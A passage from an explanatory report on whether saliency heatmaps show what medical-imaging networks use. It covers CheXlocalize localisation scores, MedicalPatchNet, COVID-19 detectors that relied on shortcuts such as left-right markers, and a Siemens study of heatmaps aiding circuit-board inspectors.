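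The images came from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The team trained the networks on labels alone, without outlines. It then made heatmaps for 668 X-rays from 500 other patients, with a separate heatmap for each of ten findings. Four of the seven methods appeared earlier in this report: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and covering parts of the image. The others were Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, both relatives of Grad-CAM, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity for an image with its activity for a baseline. The team tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three network designs and the other four methods on one, DenseNet121.

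Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their results are the human benchmark, because it would be unfair to expect a heatmap to match the reference outlines more closely than another expert does. The team told the three radiologists which findings were present, which gave them an advantage over the model. To compensate, the main comparison covers only X-rays on which the finding was present.

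The team used two measures. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest pixel of the heatmap lies inside the reference outline. Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole areas. Software first turns the heatmap into a region by keeping only the pixels above a threshold, and then computes:

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

Suppose a lesion covers 400 pixels, and the heatmap region covers 1,600 pixels and includes the whole lesion. If the brightest pixel is on the lesion, the heatmap scores a hit, but its IoU is only 400/1,600 = 0.25 because three quarters of the marked area is healthy tissue. Suppose another heatmap marks 400 pixels, half of them on the lesion. Its IoU is higher, at 200/600 = 0.33, but it scores a miss if its brightest pixel is outside the lesion. A radiologist who only wants to know where to look needs a hit, while one who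 wants to judge how far the disease extends needs good overlap.

### The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally located the findings best, so the team compared this combination with the human benchmark. Its average IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). It did significantly worse on IoU for five findings and better for two, and worse on hit rate for seven and better for none.

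Lung lesions, such as nodules, had the largest gap on both measures. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 65.9% below, although there were few examples and the interval for the hit rate runs from 35% to 92%. (Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, a trade-press report, gives the 76.2% without saying that it applies only to lung lesions.)

A network can also recognise something very well while its heatmaps miss it. The model's AUROC for support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes, was 0.969. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the brightest point of the heatmap fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists' points, and the IoU was 0.163.

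Grad-CAM's best result relative to the benchmark radiologists was for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Its IoU was 128.1% higher than theirs. But the radiologists agreed poorly with one another on this finding, and the benchmark group's points fell inside the reference outlines only 51% of the time. Overlap between the two groups was greatest for an enlarged heart, and even there the IoU was 0.720. The CheXlocalize team notes that radiologists use some discretion in drawing boundaries and that teaching differs between institutions and countries. All three benchmark radiologists had qualified in Vietnam, so some of the disagreement may reflect training. Scoring higher than the benchmark radiologists here means matching more closely how the two reference radiologists draw outlines.

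The results also overstate how well a single network would perform, because the team averaged predictions and heatmaps over several trained versions of each network. When it used only the best version for each finding, IoU fell for all ten findings and the hit rate fell for six.

### Small findings, thin findings and the grid

The team measured the size and shape of each outlined finding and checked how these related to IoU. IoU rose by about 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding and fell by about 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated. It was also lower for irregular shapes. The same features predicted how far Grad-CAM fell behind the radiologists.

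The team suggests that the cause is the coarse grid from which Grad-CAM maps are enlarged. Suppose the network's final layer has 7 by 7 cells and the film is 35 cm square. Each cell then covers 5 cm by 5 cm, and a 1 cm by 1 cm nodule fills 1/25 of it. Even if the heatmap marks only the right cell, the IoU is 0.04.

CheXlocalize's own Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 cells and were enlarged to fit X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. On the same imaginary film, each cell would span 2.5 cm and the nodule would fill 16% of it. Thin objects also score poorly. A tube half a centimetre wide that crosses a row of these cells fills a fifth of their area, so even a heatmap that marks exactly the cells the tube crosses gets an IoU of 0.2, not far above the score for support devices.

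But the grid can't be the whole explanation. Integrated gradients produces a value for every pixel, yet it located findings less well than Grad-CAM overall, and its maps were so speckled that the team had to blur them before measuring overlap. Grad-CAM also fell further behind on hit rate, which doesn't require a fine boundary, than on IoU.

The team also found that IoU rose with the model's confidence for every finding, which suggests that heatmaps may be safer to use when the model makes a confident positive prediction. The rank correlation over all findings was a modest 0.285, and part of it comes from how the team calculated IoU. For this analysis they included the model's errors and treated a heatmap as blank if the predicted probability was below a cut-off. A diseased X-ray with a low probability therefore got an IoU of zero no matter where its heatmap was brightest. The hit rate used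 no such cut-off, and it correlated positively with confidence for only four of the ten findings. A radiologist who sees a high probability therefore shouldn't assume that the bright spot is in the right place.

### What a miss proves

A heatmap may overlap poorly with the disease because the model uses the wrong part of the X-ray, in which case a faithful heatmap should miss the disease. Alternatively, the model may use the right part while the heatmap method produces a misleading map, and a developer who trusts that map will reject a sound model. Both problems may also occur together. The CheXlocalize paper describes these possibilities and acknowledges that its scores can't distinguish between them.

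Good overlap between a heatmap and the disease doesn't prove that the heatmap shows what the network used, either. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every X-ray without one carries "L". A network learns to read the letters and ignores the bones. A method that highlights the letter explains this network perfectly but never marks a fracture, so it scores lower on the localisation test than a method that highlights bones at random and sometimes lands on one.

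Real findings can produce a similar effect that isn't due to chance. An enlarged heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so someone could score many hits by pasting the same bright blob over the middle of each heart, without running a network.

A model may also need only part of what a radiologist outlines. To mark an enlarged heart, radiologists usually draw around the whole organ or point to it. Wienholt and colleagues observe that heatmaps tend to highlight only the edges of the heart that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. Both ways of marking it are reasonable, but the heatmap gets a low IoU, and its brightest point may fall just outside the radiologist's outline. In pneumothorax, where air collects between the lung and the chest wall, part of the evidence is the absence of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest, and there is no obvious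 correct way for a heatmap to mark an absence.

A radiologist diagnosing a patient still can't rely on the heatmap to show where the disease is. If the bright area is in the wrong place, it matters little at that moment whether the network or the heatmap method caused the error. Ridley reports Rajpurkar as saying that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The CheXlocalize results support that statement, but not the stronger claim that Grad-CAM misrepresents what chest X-ray models compute.

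### When the scores and the eye disagree

Some tests need no outlines because they measure how the highlighted pixels affect the model's output. Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, tried two such tests on chest X-rays and brain scans. They blurred each image completely, then restored its pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest. At each stage they recorded the model's output and the amount of information in the image, calculated from the spread of its grey levels. A good heatmap should restore the right prediction early, which gives a larger area under the curve of output against information. One test uses the model's probability for the class as the output, and the other uses its accuracy.

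The table gives the probability scores for a network that sorted chest X-rays into normal, lung opacity and COVID-19. Guided integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are variants meant to reduce noise. XRAI scores whole regions, and ScoreCAM is similar to Grad-CAM but doesn't use gradients. The last column gives Brima and Atemkeng's visual judgement.

| Heatmap | Score | How it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 | Dispersed |
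| Integrated gradients | 0.711 | Dispersed |
| Random pixels | 0.683 | – |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.639 | Dispersed |
| XRAI | 0.610 | In between |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 | Focused |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 | Focused |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 | Focused |

The three heatmaps that looked best scored lowest, all below random pixels. On the brain scans, random pixels scored highest, at 0.705 compared with 0.579 for ScoreCAM. Brima and Atemkeng suggest that the random selection may have kept some critical regions by chance, but chance seems an unlikely explanation across more than 1,300 images. Scattered sharp pixels may give the network a rough view of the whole picture, while a focused heatmap restores one area and leaves the rest blurred. If so, the score favours spread-out maps regardless of what the model used. The partly blurred images also look unlike anything in the training data,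 an objection Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised against tests that remove pixels.

Brima and Atemkeng found that the accuracy score matched their visual judgement better. This was true for the brain scans, where ScoreCAM came first and XRAI second, but the match was weak for the X-rays. There, XRAI scored 0.055, while Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM, whose maps they had praised, scored 0.000. The X-rays had no expert outlines to check the heatmaps against. The network also recognised only 7 of the 19 COVID-19 cases in its test set, so even heatmaps that look clinically sensible deserve suspicion.

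### A classifier that averages its patches

If no test can say for certain whether a heatmap is faithful, one option is to build a network whose map follows from the way it computes its answer. MedicalPatchNet does this by cutting each X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches. The same network scores every patch separately, without any information about the others, and the model averages the scores and converts the average into a probability:

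Z = (1/64) Σᵢ zᵢ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z))

With only four patches and scores of 6, 1, −1 and −2, the average is 1 and the probability is 73%. If the first patch had scored 0, the average would have been −0.5 and the probability 38%. The heatmap shows the patch scores themselves, with evidence for the finding in red and evidence against it in blue. A patch affects the result only through its score, so the map shows every region that affected the result.

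Wienholt and colleagues trained MedicalPatchNet on CheXpert and compared it with an ordinary network of the same type (EfficientNetV2-S) that received the whole image. For the ten CheXlocalize findings, the average AUROC was almost identical, at 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the ordinary network. Over all 14 CheXpert labels, it was 0.902 against 0.911, and MedicalPatchNet detected 76.3% of positive cases against 79.8%. Performance dropped most for pneumonia, where larger patches improved it. A model that only averages patch scores can't properly combine evidence from distant parts of the chest, which some diagnoses need. Pulmonary congestion, for example, often involves both an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs.

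They then measured hit rates on the CheXlocalize outlines. "Raw" maps use the patch scores, and "scaled" maps use those scores multiplied by the model's final probability. All figures are percentages.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet, raw | MedicalPatchNet, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (any abnormal pale area) | 55.9 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 87.0 | 40.6 | 38.9 | 49.0 |
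| Enlarged heart | 97.2 | 37.6 | 26.9 | 46.4 |
| Consolidation | 51.0 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 76.9 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| Widened centre of the chest | 95.7 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 41.9 |
| Lung lesion | 85.0 | 21.6 | 56.4 | 28.1 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 71.8 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 46.6 |
| Pneumothorax | 100.0 | 19.5 | 79.4 | 49.8 |
| Support devices | 93.3 | 27.2 | 66.8 | 40.9 |
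| Average | 81.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 47.1 |

The raw maps have the highest average of the automatic methods, but they beat Grad-CAM on only four findings. Their lead comes mostly from support devices, pneumothorax and lung lesions, and the last two have so few examples that the estimates are very uncertain. The scaled maps beat Grad-CAM on nine findings, usually by smaller margins. Grad-CAM did much better in the 2022 study, which used a different network and averaged many heatmaps. Its hit rate there was 29.4% below the radiologists' average, which works out to about 57%. MedicalPatchNet therefore locates disease better than Grad-CAM on one comparable network, but less well than Grad-CAM did in the 2022 study on the same X-rays.

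IoU gives a different order again. On X-rays where the finding was present and the method marked a region, Grad-CAM reached 0.227 and Grad-CAM++ 0.238, while MedicalPatchNet reached at most 0.168. MedicalPatchNet scored higher only when Wienholt and colleagues included false alarms and missed cases, with 0.069 for its scaled maps and 0.056 for its raw maps, against 0.052 for Grad-CAM. They consider this version more relevant to clinics, where misleading regions do the most harm. But a false alarm has an IoU of zero wherever the region lies, so the combined figure partly rewards blank maps. Scaling multiplies the map by the model's probability for the finding, so the map fades when that probability is low. This probably explains much of the scaled version's lead.

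The design's guarantee also has limits. On a 35 cm film each patch would be more than 4 cm wide, and the map can't show what inside a patch produced its score. Wienholt and colleagues smooth the blocks by shifting the image slightly, running the model again and averaging the maps. Shifts of 16 pixels require 16 runs, and single-pixel shifts require 4,096. Only the raw, unshifted map adds up exactly to the original score. The hit rates seem to come from smoothed maps, because the raw and scaled results differ widely. Within a single run, scaling multiplies every patch by the same probability, so it can't change which patch is brightest.

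Wienholt and colleagues trained two other networks with built-in explanations, which classify an image by comparing its parts with typical examples learned in training. Neither became a reliable classifier for the 14 labels.

On one X-ray, the models wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all four kinds of heatmap pointed to a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. MedicalPatchNet's map traced the tube most clearly. The location scores don't reflect this because the X-ray had no pneumothorax for a radiologist to outline, so the hit rate excluded it and its IoU was zero.

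## COVID-19 detectors: finding out that a model uses the wrong cue

A model that diagnoses a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) from the chest tube used to treat it has learned a shortcut. A radiologist reading one X-ray can do little about that, but developers and auditors can, because they decide whether to trust, repair or discard the model and can check thousands of images before any patient depends on it. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the disease may be what they need, if it helps them find the cue the model uses.

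### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known demonstration, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique without a neural network. Both recognised horses very accurately.

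Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also works for Fisher vectors, gave very different heatmaps for the network and the Fisher vector classifier. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag there naming their source, and nobody had noticed that these tags were typical of horse pictures.

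Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the term as another name for relying on a shortcut.

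Going through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and somebody who sees ten good ones may stop before the eleventh. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated the sorting, in a procedure they call Spectral Relevance Analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to the ones most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
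4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues, a list of numbers that the clustering produces. If there are four clearly separate groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger.
5. Have a person look at each group.

The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for the horse class fell into four groups. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the sport's setting. The other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

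The procedure also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network only accepts square images, so the software pads the edges of other pictures. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this fault when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

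A person still has to recognise that a group of heatmaps shows something wrong. The method also compares heatmaps position by position, which is presumably why the same tag formed two groups. A cue that appears in a different place in every image would be harder to find this way.

### How the COVID-19 detectors got their data

In 2020, many researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) were suspicious of the training data, as they explain in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. In many of these projects, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the typeface of a label, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues assembled one dataset in this way and a second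 that they expected to be better.

| | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from journal figures and websites | 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

The researchers trained networks using DenseNet-121, a design that several of the published detectors had used, on one dataset and tested them on both. Training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce different networks. The researchers built and audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

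DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUROC above 0.99 for both datasets on new X-rays from the sources used in training. When they tested the networks on the other dataset, the AUROC was only 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, so the supposedly better dataset didn't solve the problem. The networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing (0.5), respectively. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team works, described this as accuracy "reduced by half", which is not the same thing.

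DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. X-rays in journal figures may also show unusually obvious disease, which would make Dataset I easier. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The remaining explanation was that the networks used features of the source, though this test couldn't identify which ones.

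### From suspicion to proof

To find cues the model might be using, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They used COVID-19-negative X-rays from the training data as baselines, so each heatmap shows which parts of an X-ray make its score differ from those of typical negative ones.

Some heatmaps marked the lungs. Many also marked the letters that radiographers place on a film to show left or right, and arrows that appeared only in the pictures from journals and websites. Others marked the image edges, the heart's outline or the diaphragm. The heatmap for one positive X-ray was brightest in the bottom corners, and the heatmap for another highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places outside the lungs, but a heatmap can also misrepresent what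 a network uses.

The second method used image-generating networks instead of heatmaps. The team trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the generated X-rays from real ones, and trained the generators to produce images that those networks would classify as real. They also added a rule that an X-ray converted in one direction and then back should match the original, which makes the generators less likely to produce an X-ray that looks like a different patient's.

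The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would. They also added and removed the left–right markers and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes show how the positive and negative collections differ, but a detector need not use every difference. The team's detectors reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class, so the alterations included most of what the detectors used. But because the generators had changed the lungs, markers and borders all at once, the result couldn't separate the effect of the disease from that of the shortcuts.

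DeGrave and colleagues proved that the model used the wrong cues by changing one thing in the X-rays at a time. They swapped only the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images. They recorded the model's output as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50%. The last two columns of the table convert their results to probabilities.

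| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray has its shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

Any crude edit might change a network's output, so the researchers repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as swapping the marker did. In each of the other two tests, only four of the 1,000 random patches raised the score more than the real edit did.

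The marker was therefore enough to shift the diagnosis of the negative X-ray from near-certainty to about even odds, but the positive X-ray remained clearly positive without its own marker. These numbers are for individual X-rays and don't measure how much of the networks' overall accuracy came from markers.

The test on the other dataset doesn't settle that either, because some shortcuts work in both places. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. The positioning cue also carried over to new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease, which is a reasonable inference, though they didn't measure the share directly. A model that passes an auditor's external test may therefore still rely on a shortcut.

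DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably used these detectors rarely or never in patient care, since they usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it isn't clear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

The heatmaps narrowed the search, but the markers could also be found without them. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays in each collection, pixel by pixel, which requires no neural network, and the averages show the differences in markers and borders. The team also started with a strong suspicion, which most people who look at a heatmap don't have.

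### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a wrong cue to someone who did not already suspect one. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In some of the training data, they added a cue to one class only: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

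The test of whether a network relied on the cue was to add it to images that the network had put in other classes. If the network then put more than 85% of them in the class where the cue had been planted, it counted as a shortcut model. It counted as sound if fewer than 10% changed class this way for every cue and class tested.

They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The first, second and fourth rows of the table show how similar each heatmap is to an ideal one that marks only the planted cue. The scores are for bone age.

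| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, tagged image, against ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, tagged image, against ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against sound model, images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut model, blurred background, against ideal heatmap | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

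The first row shows that all four methods marked the tag fairly well for networks that relied on it, but they marked it only somewhat less for networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the tag better in networks that ignored it (0.76) than in those that relied on it (0.71). A tag has sharp edges, which some heatmaps pick up whatever the network has learned. A bright tag is therefore a reason for an auditor to remove it and run the model again, but not yet enough to call the model faulty.

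In the third row, three of the methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the two models, by Adebayo and colleagues' own scale. They take this row as evidence that heatmaps of untagged images don't reveal the shortcut, but the numbers are less clear. These heatmaps can't mark a tag that isn't in the image, and an auditor, who usually has just one model, would hardly notice the other differences without a sound model for comparison.

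This also explains how Lapuschkin and colleagues found a cue they hadn't known about. They ran their method on the horse pictures that contained it. An auditor with access to the training images can do the same, but one who tests a finished model only on images without the cue can't.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when somebody tested for them, but not the blur. When the concepts were only parts of the hand, the results gave no sign of a problem. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on a particular prediction. For a tagged X-ray, a shortcut model's top-ranked images included more tagged ones, but the user has to choose a tagged X-ray and notice the pattern to discover the shortcut.

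Finally, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
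|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. In their table, though, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning rated the shortcut model a point below the sound one, while those who saw only the prediction rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, but a rating of 3 wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

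The choice of explanation method matters even when the cue is visible. *When Explanations Lie*, a MICCAI Educational Challenge notebook for medical imaging students, trains a small network on children's chest X-rays that have a bright square added in one corner if the label is pneumonia and in the opposite corner if it is normal. The network classifies every test image with a square correctly. Without the squares, its accuracy is 67.1%, hardly better than the 62.5% it would get by always answering "pneumonia".

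For one marked X-ray, the notebook calculates how much of each heatmap falls on the square. The result is almost 100% for covering parts of the image, 57% for integrated gradients, 26% for plain gradients and 2% for Grad-CAM. The square fills 1.6% of the picture, so a heatmap of one uniform colour would have done about as well as Grad-CAM. Yet greying out both corners lowered the probability of pneumonia from practically 100% to 40%. (The covering patch was exactly the size of the square, which probably helped that method.)

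### Cues that are everywhere in the image

A marker can show up as a bright spot on a heatmap. Brightness, contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and the processing software, are harder to spot because they affect the whole image. Suppose a 100-pixel marker raises the model's score by 5. If the pixels share the credit equally, each gets 0.05. If the overall brightness of a 50,000-pixel image raises the score by the same amount, each pixel gets 0.0001 and none stands out.

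Contrast is more treacherous. A simple measure of it is the variance of the grey values xᵢ around their average m, and its gradient is easy to work out:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)²

∂V/∂xᵢ = 2(xᵢ − m)/N

If a network measured only contrast, its gradient would be largest for the pixels furthest from the average grey. On a chest X-ray, air-filled lungs are among the darkest areas. If the average is 120, a lung pixel of 40 gets 16 times the weight of a soft-tissue pixel of 125. The network could therefore produce a heatmap that highlights the lungs, and a radiologist would find it convincing. A network that measured only sharpness would highlight edges, including the ribs and lung borders.

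The blur experiment supports the same conclusion. Across the three tasks, heatmaps for models that relied on blur scored 0.13 to 0.35 against the ideal, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag. The blur was at least confined to the background, so an ideal heatmap existed.

Examining the data may be a better way to find such cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks called "detectives", each of which responds to one type of cue, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset, with an AUROC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test revealed both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes may still contain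 shortcuts for which nobody has built a detective.

### Repairing the model

The most direct repair is to train on data without the shortcut. In the student notebook, the same kind of network trained on unmarked X-rays reached 87.5% on unmarked test images, 20 percentage points more than the network trained on X-rays with the squares. In real datasets, the shortcut can rarely be removed so completely. Dataset II was meant to provide better data, but networks trained on it still did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing X-rays the way the model's future users will, and training models to grade the visible signs of disease instead of predicting a yes-or-no test result.

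Some techniques are meant to make a network ignore where an image came from. They can't work when every positive X-ray comes from one source and every negative one from another, because the source and the diagnosis are then the same information, and a network can't ignore the source and still learn the diagnosis.

Masking removes everything outside the lungs before the image reaches the network. This eliminates markers, corners and shoulders, but leaves any difference in contrast or sharpness inside the lungs. Bassi and Attux used masking in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. Their model's heatmaps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but its performance still differed between internal and external data, which the researchers attributed to bias in the datasets. The heatmaps alone would have given the false impression that masking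 had solved the problem.

A developer can also correct the explanations during training. The usual approach adds a penalty whenever the heatmap lights up a forbidden area:

loss = classification error + λ × Σ (attribution of pixel i)², summed over the forbidden pixels

λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Rieger and others (2020) in which penalties on attributions helped networks avoid shortcuts. But someone has to mark the pixels the network should ignore, which is possible for a hospital tag but not for contrast. The penalty also acts on the heatmap, so if the attribution method is unfaithful, a network could satisfy the penalty and still use the tag. Swapping the tags again after retraining would reveal this, because a repaired model's score should barely change.

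## Circuit-board inspection at Siemens: heatmaps that improved the work

A factory inspector has a few seconds to decide whether a product is good. In that time the inspector also has the model's advice to look at, but doesn't audit the model. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested whether a heatmap helps people make such decisions better than the prediction alone. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran one experiment with workers at a Siemens factory and another with radiologists. People with heatmaps did better in both experiments, but probably for different reasons.

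### Two hundred circuit boards

The factory experiment took place in Zug, Switzerland, in June and July 2021. All 56 available workers from one shift took part. Six ran out of time, and Senoner and colleagues excluded two more, one who approved every board and one who did far worse than the rest. The remaining 48 had worked there for 13.8 years on average.

Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards from photographs on a screen, or about ten seconds per board. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, with missing, wrong or faulty components. Everyone saw a reference photograph of a faultless board, as is usual at Siemens, and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Workers learned from the instructions that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it made them.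 Twenty-two workers had only these aids, while the other 26 also saw a heatmap with suspected defects in warm colours.

This was an anomaly heatmap, which shows where an image differs from normal examples. The software had 200 photographs of faultless boards and no examples of defects. As Senoner and colleagues explain in the supplement to their preprint, it compared each new board with these photographs using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are. In its usual form, the index compares two images x and y one small window at a time:

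s = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance of the brightness, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows get a value of 1. Windows with the same brightness and contrast but unrelated patterns get a value close to 0.

The average over all windows gives the similarity of the whole image. If 98 of a board's 100 windows match perfectly and two don't match at all, the average is 0.98. That number doesn't show where the problem is, but a heatmap can colour the two windows. Senoner and colleagues rescaled the similarity to run from 0 to 100. The procedure they describe doesn't use a neural network. The score and the heatmap both come from comparing the board with faultless ones, so faithfulness is much less of a worry than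 with Grad-CAM.

### Fewer missed defects and fewer rejected good boards

A worker who approved all 200 boards would be right 86% of the time and catch no defects. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (good boards approved / all good boards + defective boards rejected / all defective boards)

Approving everything gives 50%, the same as guessing.

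| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Share of defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Defects found, out of 28 | about 23 | about 26 | 26 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | about 8 | about 1 | 3 |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

The number of rejected good boards can be calculated from the two percentages above it. In the score-only group, for example, workers approved 2 × 88.6 − 82.0 = 95.2% of good boards, so they rejected 4.8% of the 172 good boards, or about 8.

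The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the share of defects found by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). These intervals are wide because the groups were small. The result doesn't depend much on which workers were excluded. With all 56 workers included, the difference in balanced accuracy is 8.1 points. However, the difference in defects found loses statistical significance under one of the alternative exclusion rules.

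The groups didn't differ significantly in speed, but five of the six workers who ran out of time had only the score, so the heatmap may have helped the slowest workers finish.

### Overruling a correct score

On its own, the AI made five mistakes on the 200 boards: three false alarms and two missed defects. The average worker who saw only its score made about 13. These workers would have made fewer than half as many mistakes if they had always followed the score.

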